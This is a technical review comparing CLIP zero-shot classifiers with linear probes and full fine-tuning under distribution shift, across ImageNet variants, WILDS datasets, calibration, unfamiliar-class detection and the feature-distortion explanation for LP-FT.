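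Suppose a developer expects a mixture of familiar and shifted pictures. If s is the shifted share, the probe gets more pictures right than the zero-shot classifier as long as

11.6 × (1 − s) > 1.5 × s,

which holds until about 89% of the pictures are shifted. For full fine-tuning, the limit is 77%. A developer who wants the most correct answers overall should therefore usually choose a learned head, unless almost all of the pictures will be unlike the training set. The zero-shot classifier's advantage is that its ImageNet score is a better guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

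The mean over five test sets also hides large differences between them. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the same model on four of the sets, with a row for ordinary fine-tuning taken from the StarFT paper.

| Classifier | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
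| Zero-shot | 61.9 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 55.4 |
| Linear probe, Goyal and colleagues | 69.8 | 70.8 | 46.4 | 46.9 | 52.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, Morelli and colleagues | 71.7 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 49.1 | – |
| Full fine-tuning, Goyal and colleagues | 71.2 | 66.1 | 37.8 | 46.1 | 53.3 |

On ImageNet-V2, training on labels raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points. These photos were collected by repeating the procedure that produced the training set, so most of what a head learns from the labels still applies. If new data differ from old data only this much, heads trained on labels are clearly better than zero-shot classifiers.

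On ImageNet-R, every learned classifier lost at least 6 points. ImageNet contains very few drawings or paintings, so a head trained on its labels learns to recognize photographed objects. Zero-shot CLIP scored higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet itself, perhaps partly because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes.

The losses on ImageNet-A have a different explanation. Its makers chose photos that an ImageNet-trained network gets wrong, whereas CounterAnimal's makers chose photos based on CLIP's errors. ImageNet-A therefore concentrates on the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet. A classifier that learns from ImageNet labels may pick up some of the same weaknesses, and ImageNet-A will show them more clearly than an ordinary sample of hard photos would.

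The two fine-tuning rows also differ considerably from each other. On the four sets that both cover, zero-shot CLIP averages 59.5%, the fine-tuned model in Morelli and colleagues 59.1%, and the one in Goyal and colleagues 55.3%. A third fine-tuned ViT-B/16, in *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024), averages 53.7%. The ImageNet accuracies of these three fine-tuned models lie within 0.7 points of each other, so a developer who checked only ID accuracy would have missed the difference in robustness. How much robustness a model loses in ordinary fine-tuning thus depends on details of the training recipe. Robust fine-tuning methods in the same tables beat zero-shot CLIP on both ID accuracy and average OOD accuracy.

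### Five possible causes

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, separates five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of pictures in it, language used during training, language prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

Earlier work had already shown that size alone does not change effective robustness. To test whether the contrastive loss does, Fang and colleagues evaluated models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet pictures with contrastive losses but without text. One example is SimCLR, which trains an encoder to give two altered copies of the same picture similar embeddings. The models had little or no effective robustness.

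To test the effect of language during training, Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions, a dataset in which the same pictures have both captions and class labels. They traced 463,622 ImageNet training pictures back to Flickr and recovered their titles, descriptions and tags. This text contains the class name for 94% of the pictures. They then trained a CLIP model on the pictures and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image encoder on the pictures and labels. If language made models robust, the CLIP model should have risen above the trend line of ordinary models, but on most of the tests both models followed roughly the same line.

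Half a million captions may have been too few to teach a text encoder much, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million captions. They trained only the image encoder from scratch. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

To test the effect of prompts, researchers tried more than a hundred variations on a trained CLIP model, changing the sentence templates, the class names and the number of synonyms. Some templates surrounded the class name with random words. A few variations increased effective robustness, but only by making the classifier much less accurate. Replacing some of a classifier's answers with random guesses has the same effect.

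To test the remaining cause, the kind of pictures, Fang and colleagues used the YFCC pictures, on which CLIP becomes robust. They started with an encoder that other researchers had trained with SimCLR on the pictures alone. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and kept only pictures whose captions matched exactly one class. This gave them 1.7 million labeled pictures, about 11% of the set, on which they trained an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy.

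| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The ordinary classifier had no text encoder or class descriptions, and its head was trained on labels. It was still nearly as accurate as CLIP and had similar effective robustness. Robustness improved when the training images changed from ImageNet to YFCC, but not when language was added to ImageNet.

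This result is compatible with the 16-label experiment of Radford and colleagues, in which the text head was more robust than a learned head on the same encoder. The learned head in that experiment was trained on ImageNet labels, whereas the one in the YFCC experiment was trained on labels for more varied pictures. Fitting a head to a narrow collection of pictures makes a classifier fragile, but learning from labels need not. A text head lets the developer skip that narrow fitting. Its quality therefore depends on the varied data from which the text encoder learned, which also explains why it can inherit spurious cues from those data.

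Fang and colleagues point out that language still has an indirect role. Captions come with the pictures, so developers can train on a huge and varied collection without paying people to label it consistently. The YFCC experiment also relied on captions, since its labels were derived from them.

The experiments do not rule out a direct effect of language. The CLIP model trained on ImageNet-Captions reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and differences in robustness are hard to see at that level. Fang and colleagues also trained CLIP on all of ImageNet with captions such as "a photo of a dog". This model was as accurate as a normal classifier and no more robust, but its captions contained no information beyond the class name. None of the experiments included an accurate model trained on ImageNet pictures with rich captions.

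### Removing the pictures that resemble the tests

If the pretraining pictures explain CLIP's robustness, the reason may be that varied pictures teach an encoder features that work on new kinds of data. Or the pretraining set may contain pictures like those in the tests, in which case the tests are not really OOD for CLIP.

Radford and colleagues looked for near-duplicates of test pictures in CLIP's training data. Across 35 datasets, the median share of test pictures with a near-duplicate was 2.2%, and leaving those pictures out rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. But a sketch of a different violin in the training data could also help a model recognize a sketched violin, and a search for duplicates wouldn't find that sketch.

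Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how similar each test picture was to its closest training picture. They used the public LAION-400M collection because OpenAI's training data are private. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 35% of sketches correctly when the collection held nothing similar, and up to 69% when it held a duplicate.

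To find out how much such pictures contribute, they made LAION as unlike the tests as ImageNet is:

1. For each test picture, find the most similar picture in the ImageNet training set, and note the similarity.
2. Delete every LAION picture that is more similar to the test picture than that.
3. Add the ImageNet training pictures to the remaining collection and train CLIP from scratch.

Matching LAION to ImageNet-Sketch in this way removed 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to get about 14%, so removing the pictures eliminated roughly 5 points of a 36-point advantage. On ImageNet-R, the corresponding procedure lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similarity to the tests was one cause of CLIP's performance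 but not the main one.

A year later, part of the same group challenged that conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They noted that the procedure removes a sketch of a dog if it closely resembles a test picture, but leaves millions of other sketches, from which a model can learn what sketches look like in general. They estimated that at least 6.4% of the pictures left after the earlier deletions were drawings, paintings or other renditions.

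They labeled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand as photos, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on these labels to sort the whole collection. This gave 57 million pictures that were almost certainly photos. They then trained CLIP ViT-B/32 models on three datasets of equal size and tested them on several sets of photos and several of renditions.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photos | Accuracy on renditions |
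|---|---|---|
| 57 million photos | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 44 million photos and 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| 57 million random LAION pictures | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by almost half. It fell further, to 17.8%, when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed stray ordinary photos from the rendition tests. Replacing fewer than a quarter of the training photos with renditions restored all the lost accuracy. The pattern was similar for training sets from 4 to 57 million pictures, so more photos would probably not have solved the problem.

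However, the photo-only model kept its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. CLIP's robustness therefore seems to have at least two sources. Its robustness on unusual photos comes from something in a large and varied collection of photos, while its robustness on drawings and paintings comes mostly from having seen such images in training. The second source is less impressive as generalization, but it still helps a user whose pictures include drawings.

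This changes how we should compare zero-shot and learned heads. In Morelli and colleagues, fine-tuning hurt performance most on ImageNet-R. CLIP had already seen many renditions during pretraining, and fitting it to ImageNet photos made it worse at using what it had learned from them. When a kind of picture is also missing from the pretraining data, there is no such knowledge for the text head to preserve.

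Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP correctly classified 88% of the images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, while logistic regression on the raw pixels did better. They found almost nothing resembling MNIST in CLIP's training data. They say CLIP tries to get around the problem of generalization by training on so much data that nearly everything becomes in-distribution, and they call this hope naive. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that, except on natural distribution shifts such as the ImageNet variants, zero-shot CLIP was generally no more robust than corresponding standard models on its benchmark.

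The 2024 experiments don't rule out some benefit from language either. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite work by Xue and colleagues from the same year in which rich captions seemed to improve robustness.

### Effective robustness when training sets differ

Because the ranking of CLIP and ImageNet models can flip with the choice of ID test set, Shi and colleagues predict OOD accuracy from two ID scores, x on ImageNet and y on a test set drawn from the other model's training data:

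logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b.

The trend line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is how far a model lies above it. The plane was fitted to models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION pictures, and on mixtures of the two. LAION has no class labels, so its test set was made by matching captions with class names.

ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variance in the models' ImageNet-R accuracy, while both ID scores together explained 98%. Using both scores also reduced the LAION models' average effective robustness over four shifted test sets from 5.96 points to 0.00. For larger public CLIP models trained on LAION, which were not used to fit the plane, it fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

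Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers once the evaluation accounts for their training data. This agrees with Fang and colleagues that the data matter most. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that 8% to 14% of LAION consists of renditions, such as drawings, so a test set sampled from LAION probably contains them too. A model that is good at drawings will score higher on that test set, and controlling for the score removes part of the advantage that the measure was supposed to detect. The result shows that CLIP's OOD accuracy is about what we would expect from its training data, but CLIP may still be better than an ImageNet model at recognizing a sketch.

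The method also requires a test set from each model's training data, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it directly to the original CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) kept ImageNet as the reference in order to study shifts away from ImageNet in particular. On that basis, zero-shot CLIP models were the most robust. Fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced their advantage but left a significant part of it, and CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions had no advantage. These choices don't affect the comparison in Goyal and colleagues, where all three classifiers start from the same pretrained encoder and OOD accuracy can be compared directly.

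### Confidence under shift

A classifier that makes more errors on unfamiliar pictures can still be safe to use if its confidence falls accordingly, because a person can then check the answers it gives with low confidence. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

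Zero-shot classifiers should be less overconfident on the shifted sets because their accuracy drops less. Suppose each classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy on ImageNet and stays the same on the shifted sets. Its overconfidence on those sets would then equal its robustness gap, which in the figures from Goyal and colleagues is 9.6 points for the zero-shot classifier, 22.7 for the probe and 26.6 for the fine-tuned model. In practice, confidence usually drops somewhat on harder pictures, so these numbers only illustrate the risk.

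Researchers disagree about whether zero-shot CLIP is well calibrated. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) describes good calibration as an inherent strength of the pretrained model. But *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compared many models on ImageNet and several of its variants, and found that zero-shot CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than others. Calibration depended most on the source and amount of pretraining data, as accuracy did.

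The same study found that fine-tuning raised both accuracy and calibration error on every test set, and that few fine-tuned models were better calibrated than their zero-shot versions. So a zero-shot classifier seems to be better calibrated than a fine-tuned version of itself, even if it has no such advantage over classifiers in general. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), apparently an earlier version of the study, instead reports lower calibration error after fine-tuning. But it does so under a heading about a trade-off between calibration and accuracy, which fits the later wording better, so the later wording is more likely to be right. The accuracy gains on the shifted sets differ from the average result in Goyal and colleagues, so the training recipes probably differed.

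Developers can correct much of the calibration error afterwards with temperature scaling, which adjusts the temperature τ to change the confidence but not the chosen class. Finding the right temperature normally takes labeled pictures from the task, which a developer of a zero-shot classifier may not have. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that, for a given CLIP model, nearly the same temperature worked best across different prompts and across datasets with 10 to 1,000 classes. A developer can therefore estimate it once on an existing labeled dataset and reuse it on a new task. Reusing the temperature lowered calibration error in every setting tested, though fitting it to labels from the task worked considerably better.

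## Results on field data from the WILDS benchmarks

The ImageNet variants mostly show things that people photograph or draw and then caption. WILDS, the collection of real-world shifts, includes satellite images, tissue slides and photos from automatic wildlife cameras. Such images are probably much rarer among captioned web pictures. On these images, zero-shot CLIP does far worse than classifiers trained on labels, even when the test data are new to both.

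| Dataset | Task | What is new in the OOD test | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a camera-trap photo (182 labels, one of them "empty") | Cameras | Macro F1 |
| FMoW | Name the building or land use in a satellite image (62 classes) | Years | Accuracy in the worst region |
| Camelyon17 | Decide whether a patch of tissue contains tumor | Hospital | Accuracy |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Each species' F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of photos labeled as that species that actually show it, and recall R is the share of photos of that species that are labeled correctly.

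FMoW's training images date from before 2013 and its OOD test images from 2016 or later. Both cover the same five regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. Papers often report accuracy over all regions for the ID test but accuracy in the worst region for the OOD test, and subtracting one from the other gives a misleading robustness gap. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) lists both measures for the standard WILDS baseline. The baseline's accuracy over all regions fell from 59.7% on the ID test to 53.0% on the OOD test, a drop of 6.7 points. Subtracting its worst-region OOD accuracy, 32.3%, from 59.7% gives 27.4 points, but 20.7 of them are the difference between the worst region and the average within the OOD test.

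### No gap, but much lower scores

Goyal and colleagues ran the three classifiers from their ImageNet comparison on iWildCam and FMoW, again with CLIP ViT-B/16. The iWildCam columns give macro F1.

| Classifier | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, ID (all regions) | FMoW, OOD (worst region) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4% | 18.7% |
| Linear probe | 44.5 | 31.1 | 48.2% | 30.5% |
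| Full fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5% | 39.2% |

On iWildCam, the zero-shot classifier did slightly better at the new cameras than at the old ones, while the probe lost 13.4 points. The zero-shot classifier is clearly safer by the robustness gap, but the probe still scored almost three times as high at the new cameras. CLIP trained on neither set of cameras, so the zero-shot classifier's negative gap only means that the test set from the new cameras happened to be easier for it.

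On the WILDS benchmarks, the learned classifiers beat the zero-shot classifier on both ID and OOD accuracy. Developers therefore don't face the tradeoff found on the ImageNet variants, where the probe had higher ID accuracy but slightly lower OOD accuracy. Full fine-tuning also had higher OOD accuracy than the probe on WILDS, though it had done worse on the ImageNet variants.

Methods trained on labels can also have a small gap. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection...* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) measured ordinary accuracy on half of FMoW's classes, so its ID and OOD figures are comparable. Zero-shot CLIP got 20.1% ID and 22.6% OOD. CoOp, which learns the wording of the prompt (as numbers, not real words) from 16 labeled images per class, was nearly twice as accurate and also had no drop, with 38.0% ID and 39.5% OOD.

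*Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Chi, Gu et al., 2025) reports that zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 got 50.1% accuracy at the new hospital in Camelyon17. The two classes are about equally common, so this is no better than guessing. The paper's method reached 94.2% with the same encoder. It keeps CLIP frozen and trains a small network beside it on labeled slides from other hospitals. It also adjusts to the new hospital using 16 unlabeled images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trained head. A conventional network with neither CLIP nor this adjustment got 70.3%.

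Small differences between trained classifiers on these datasets mean little. Irie and colleagues raised worst-region accuracy on FMoW from 31.4% to 34.4% just by using 20 images per training step instead of 64. The trained classifiers beat zero-shot CLIP by much more than those 3 points.

### What the class names leave out

The low zero-shot scores could come from either the text head or the image encoder. The probe helps separate the two because it changes only the head. It achieves 84% of full fine-tuning's OOD improvement over zero-shot on iWildCam and 58% on FMoW. Goyal and colleagues also tested the three classifiers on PatchCamelyon, another set of tumor images, without a distribution shift. Zero-shot CLIP scored 56.5%, the probe 82.6% and full fine-tuning 89.1%.

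CLIP's image embeddings therefore already contain much of the information needed, but the text embeddings of the class names don't point in the right directions. FMoW class names such as "hospital" and "impoverished settlement" don't describe what these places look like from above, and "tumor" doesn't describe how tumor cells look on a stained slide. If CLIP's training data contained few captioned images of these kinds, it had little chance to learn the connection. The encoder also seems to lack some useful features, especially for satellite images, since fine-tuning it raised FMoW scores well above the probe's.

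The probe may also lead on iWildCam because training on labels teaches it which species are common, which it couldn't learn from a list of names. Training can teach it to rely on scenery too, which is a spurious cue. Irie and colleagues found that half of the cameras had recorded fewer than five different labels, so the scenery in front of a camera helps predict the animal. What the probe learns about scenery is useless or harmful at a new camera, and probably accounts for some of its drop. The probe still did far better than the text head, whose main weakness was that it could not recognize most of the animals.

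Chi and colleagues also ran tests on DomainNet, which contains images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. For each style, they compared zero-shot CLIP with the same model after ordinary training on the other five.

| Style of the test pictures | Zero-shot | Trained on the other styles |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 82.3% | 58.7% |
| Clip art | 69.9% | 68.0% |
| Paintings | 65.4% | 46.5% |
| Sketches | 62.5% | 52.5% |
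| Infographics | 48.2% | 22.5% |
| Quick drawings | 14.5% | 18.5% |

The trained model beat zero-shot CLIP on only one of the six image styles, quick drawings, where zero-shot CLIP did badly. This is almost the opposite of the WILDS result, and it fits the explanation, because captioned photos and paintings of common objects are plentiful on the web, and the objects' names are the words people would use in captions. However, ordinary training is a weak baseline here. The method of Chi and colleagues, which also learns from labels but leaves CLIP frozen, beat zero-shot CLIP on all six styles.

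A larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, helped on only one of the three WILDS datasets. Zero-shot accuracy on Camelyon17 rose to 64.2%, but worst-region accuracy on FMoW fell from 14.5% to 13.3%. On iWildCam, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 28.7% while macro F1 fell from 9.7 to 1.0. A classifier that gives nearly every photo the same common label would produce scores like these. Chi and colleagues' zero-shot scores for ViT-B/16 are a little below those of Goyal and colleagues, probably because the prompts differed.

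### The usual trend, and scores that fall off it

Effective robustness, the distance above the usual trend between ID and OOD accuracy, overstates how well zero-shot classifiers generalize here. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) reports an effective robustness of +8.5 points for zero-shot CLIP on iWildCam, but its accuracy at new cameras was 23.2 points below that of a reference model trained on all the labels. On the ImageNet variants, zero-shot CLIP's effective robustness was +30.3 points and its accuracy was 10.8 points above the reference model's. Singh and colleagues call a method robust only if both numbers are positive.

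Miller and colleagues studied what moves a classifier off the trend, using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and a newer test set collected in much the same way. Two zero-shot CLIP models lay slightly above the trend. ImageNet classifiers whose answers were restricted to the ten CIFAR-10 classes lay further above it. These classifiers had heads trained on labels, but not on CIFAR-10 labels. A classifier's position relative to the trend therefore seems to depend mainly on whether it was fitted to the ID data, and defining the classes in words is only one way to avoid that.

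They also trained linear probes on CLIP for CIFAR-10 and FMoW, and report that these generally deviated less from the trend than zero-shot prediction did. On FMoW, ID performance explained 98% of the variance in OOD performance across 162 models, after a rescaling similar to the logit. So a developer who improves a learned classifier's ID score on FMoW can expect better results on images from later years too.

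Camelyon17 is different, and gives the best argument for caution about learned classifiers. Among networks that Miller and colleagues trained from scratch, those with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. A developer could therefore see an excellent score on familiar slides and deploy a classifier that performs at chance. The zero-shot classifier also performs at chance at the new hospital, but it scores about 50% on familiar slides too, so the developer could reject it after testing it on any labeled slides. Testing a learned classifier on slides from another hospital before deployment would expose many of the bad ones.

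### Models pretrained on animals

If CLIP fails because its training data included too few relevant pictures, pretraining on the right domain should help. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) tested this on Terra Incognita, a 16-class set of camera-trap photos from the American Southwest. BioCLIP is a CLIP model trained on about 10 million pictures of plants, animals and fungi with their taxonomic names. The WildIng model and its forerunner, introduced in *CATALOG* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2024), are trained on labeled camera-trap photos taken in Africa.

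The table gives accuracy on two groups of cameras. Terra Incognita's own training photos, which only the linear probe used, came from the cameras in group A, not those in group B.

| Model | Additional training data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| BioCLIP | Plants, animals and fungi | 21.1% | 14.5% |
| CLIP with an adapter | African camera traps | 27.5% | 16.2% |
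| CATALOG | African camera traps | 48.6% | 41.9% |
| WildIng | African camera traps | 50.1% | 40.0% |
| Linear probe on CLIP | Terra Incognita | 78.1% | 67.2% |

BioCLIP did much worse than ordinary CLIP, so training on pictures of the right subject does not guarantee good results. Camera traps often produce dark, blurred photos of animals that are partly hidden or too close to the lens, and these may look quite unlike BioCLIP's training pictures. The prompts may also have suited BioCLIP poorly, because it learned taxonomic names.

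The adapter is the clearest case in which training on labels did harm. It got 84.8% on the African photos but did far worse than zero-shot CLIP on the American ones. Many of the American species were also different, and an ordinary learned head could not have been tested on them because it has no weights for species missing from its labels. A text head still works to some extent when the classes change, without the retraining a learned head needs.

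CATALOG and WildIng improved on CLIP by adding generated descriptions. ChatGPT writes short descriptions of each species' appearance, and the chat model LLaVA 1.5 describes each photo. The system measures how similar the species description is to the photo and to LLaVA's description of the photo, then averages the two similarities. Only a small network that processes LLaVA's descriptions is trained on the African labels.

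Better class descriptions did little by themselves. In the CATALOG experiments, replacing "a photo of a" with templates that mention a camera trap raised CLIP's accuracy from 39.1% to 44.3% in group A but lowered it from 34.7% to 33.7% in group B. Using ChatGPT's descriptions lowered accuracy to 37.9% in group A and raised it to 36.3% in group B. When smaller open language models wrote WildIng's descriptions instead, accuracy fell to about 29% and 21%. The linear probe did far better than any of these systems, so a few sentences about an animal's appearance were a poor substitute for labeled photos from the region.

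The chat model's descriptions were not a good substitute for the image encoder either. WildIng scored only 33.6% and 26.7% using LLaVA's text alone. Current chat models would presumably describe these photos much better than LLaVA 1.5. The CLIP results on WILDS above also come from old models, the first that OpenAI released, though Morelli and colleagues still used one of them as their baseline in 2026.

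### When labels are scarce

The learned classifiers in the first comparison were trained on many labels, about 130,000 for iWildCam. Singh and colleagues tested smaller training sets: 1,370 to 25,931 photos for iWildCam, 3,000 to 30,000 patches for Camelyon17, and 1 to about 13 pictures per class for ImageNet. They froze each encoder and trained a classifier on top. One encoder, DINO, learned from ImageNet pictures without labels or captions, by matching the embeddings of different crops of the same picture.

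The table gives ID accuracy followed by OOD accuracy, averaged over the three training-set sizes. The accuracies are per-class averages, and the WILDS figures use the OOD validation sets, so they differ somewhat from those above.

| Dataset | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, few labels | DINO, few labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.9 / 57.4 | 50.8 / 27.5 | 56.7 / 22.0 |
| iWildCam | 9.7 / 16.8 | 23.8 / 19.1 | 27.4 / 19.8 |
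| Camelyon17 | 50.5 / 51.6 | 84.9 / 77.3 | 86.9 / 84.3 |

On ImageNet, a developer with so few labels is clearly better off using the class names, while on Camelyon17 the labels are far more useful. iWildCam falls in between, since training on few labels raised accuracy by 14.1 points at the old cameras but by only 2.3 at the new ones. With the smallest training set, the zero-shot classifier might have been more accurate. Learned heads therefore need many labels to get their large lead on iWildCam.

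CLIP's encoder had no advantage over DINO's on either WILDS dataset. On Camelyon17, it scored 7 points lower at the new hospital, although DINO was trained on far fewer images and no text.

On tumor images, a linear probe trained on only a few labels can beat a zero-shot classifier. Goyal and colleagues tested both on PatchCamelyon, where the zero-shot classifier reached 56.5% accuracy. The linear probe averaged 60.4% with four labeled images per class and 67.0% with 32. The four-image results varied by several points depending on which images were sampled.

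### Recognizing unfamiliar classes

A wildlife camera may photograph a species that is not on the developer's list. A safe system should flag the photo instead of labeling it as the closest listed species. Noda and colleagues tested this on iWildCam by treating 91 animals as known and the other 90, plus the "empty" label, as unfamiliar. Each method gives every photo a familiarity score. AUROC is the chance that a photo of a known animal scores higher than one from the unfamiliar group, so guessing gives 50%.

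Three of the five zero-shot methods scored 72.5%, 76.4% and 78.7%, all higher than the best of the four methods trained on a few labeled pictures, which scored 71.4%. The other two zero-shot methods scored only about 62%, so leaving out the labels does not guarantee good detection.

Noda and colleagues scored the zero-shot method MCM and the learned CoOp prompts in the same way, so these two provide the most direct comparison. Learning the prompts lowered AUROC from 76.4% to 71.4% but raised classification accuracy at the new cameras from 14.7% to 41.4%. Fitting the prompts to the known animals apparently made some unfamiliar animals look more like the known ones.

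The classifier can detect unfamiliar photos despite its low accuracy, perhaps partly because the unfamiliar set includes empty scenes, which probably resemble none of the animal names. Telling an empty scene from an animal is easier than telling two species of deer apart.

Zero-shot detection also isn't better on every dataset. NegPrompt, which learns from labels, came last on iWildCam but first on a similar test built from ImageNet and its variants. For wildlife photos, a developer could use a learned classifier to name the animals and a zero-shot score to decide which photos a person should check. This would help little on FMoW, because every method's AUROC there was between 51% and 57%.

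## How fine-tuning changes the features, and methods that limit the damage

Full fine-tuning had higher OOD scores than a linear probe on WILDS but lower scores on the ImageNet variants. Both classifiers learned from the same labels, and the probe doesn't change the encoder, so the lower scores on the ImageNet variants probably come from how fine-tuning changes the embeddings.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten distribution shifts, using some encoders pretrained on captioned images and others on images alone. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy in-distribution and 59.3% out-of-distribution, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Most of the out-of-distribution difference comes from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and a DomainNet test in which the classifier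 is trained on sketches and tested on photographs, paintings and clip art.

### A head that starts in the wrong place

Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a two-layer linear model. In the smallest version, the encoder turns two input numbers into one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by a number v. Suppose x₂ is zero in all the training data and varies only in the OOD data. Suppose also that pretraining has produced an ideal feature, 3x₁ + 3x₂, and the correct answer is 20x₁ + 20x₂.

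A linear probe can change only v. It fits the training data when 3v = 20, so v becomes 6.67 and the prediction is 20x₁ + 20x₂. This is also correct for the OOD data.

Fine-tuning usually starts with a new head, so let v be 0. Gradient descent now changes v and the feature together. If e is the remaining error, 20 − vb₁, each small step changes v in proportion to e·b₁ and b₁ in proportion to e·v. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is zero in every training example. As a result, v² and b₁² always grow by the same amount, and b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 9. Training ends when vb₁ = 20, which happens at v = 4 and b₁ = 5. The prediction is then

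4 · (5x₁ + 3x₂) = 20x₁ + 12x₂.

The fine-tuned model fits the training data perfectly, but its response to x₂ is 40% too small. The head has adapted to a feature that fine-tuning enlarged in only one direction. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

The same thing happens with more inputs and features. If the prediction is vᵀBx, the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds the correct answers, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

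2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

For any direction u perpendicular to all the training inputs, Xu is zero, so the gradient leaves Bu unchanged. Kumar and colleagues prove that, apart from some special alignments of the data, fine-tuning from a randomly initialized head keeps the OOD error above zero throughout training, even when the pretrained features are perfect. Stopping early should therefore not solve the problem. They checked this by using the OOD test data itself to choose the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3% OOD accuracy, against 67.1% for a probe also tuned on that data.

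### Training the head first

In the example, a head that starts at v = 6.67 makes no errors on the training data, so the gradients are zero and the feature doesn't change. This suggests a two-stage procedure, LP-FT, which trains a linear probe and then fine-tunes the whole model from there. Real pretrained features are imperfect, so fine-tuning can still improve them, but it starts with smaller errors. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, LP-FT averaged 85.7% accuracy ID and 68.9% OOD, better than linear probing or fine-tuning alone. Their proof of its benefit covers only perfect features, for which the probe alone would be enough, so the evidence for LP-FT is mainly experimental.

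The text head of a zero-shot classifier is another reasonable starting point. If v starts at 6 in the example, the final prediction is about 20x₁ + 18.4x₂, which is much less distorted. But when Goyal and colleagues started plain fine-tuning from the text head, the model still lost OOD accuracy on ImageNet. It reached 81.4% ID and 54.8% OOD, compared with 81.8% and 60.5% for LP-FT with the same CLIP model. The probe in LP-FT already fits the training labels, so less error remains to change the encoder.

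Measurements on a real network support part of the theory. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the embeddings of ID pictures by an average of 0.0188 and those of OOD pictures by 0.0167. The ID embeddings moved farther, as predicted, but the OOD embeddings still moved 89% as far, whereas the linear model has directions in which nothing moves. LP-FT had a much clearer effect, moving both kinds of embedding less than a fifteenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

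The theory applies when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. With an encoder from an older pretraining method, fine-tuning scored 71% OOD on Living-17, compared with 66% for the probe. Fine-tuning also scored higher on CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation of the CIFAR-10 test set, with 92.3% compared with the probe's 82.7%.

These conditions may also explain the results on satellite images. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on images from North America and tested them on Africa and Europe, apparently with an encoder pretrained on unlabeled satellite images. The probe got 36.6% and fine-tuning got 32.0%. Goyal and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better than the probe on FMoW with CLIP, whose features seem to suit satellite images less well. The two tests use different shifts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

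### Robustness fades before training ends

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. It peaked partway through training and then declined. By the end, it had vanished on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks that started from random weights never had much effective robustness.

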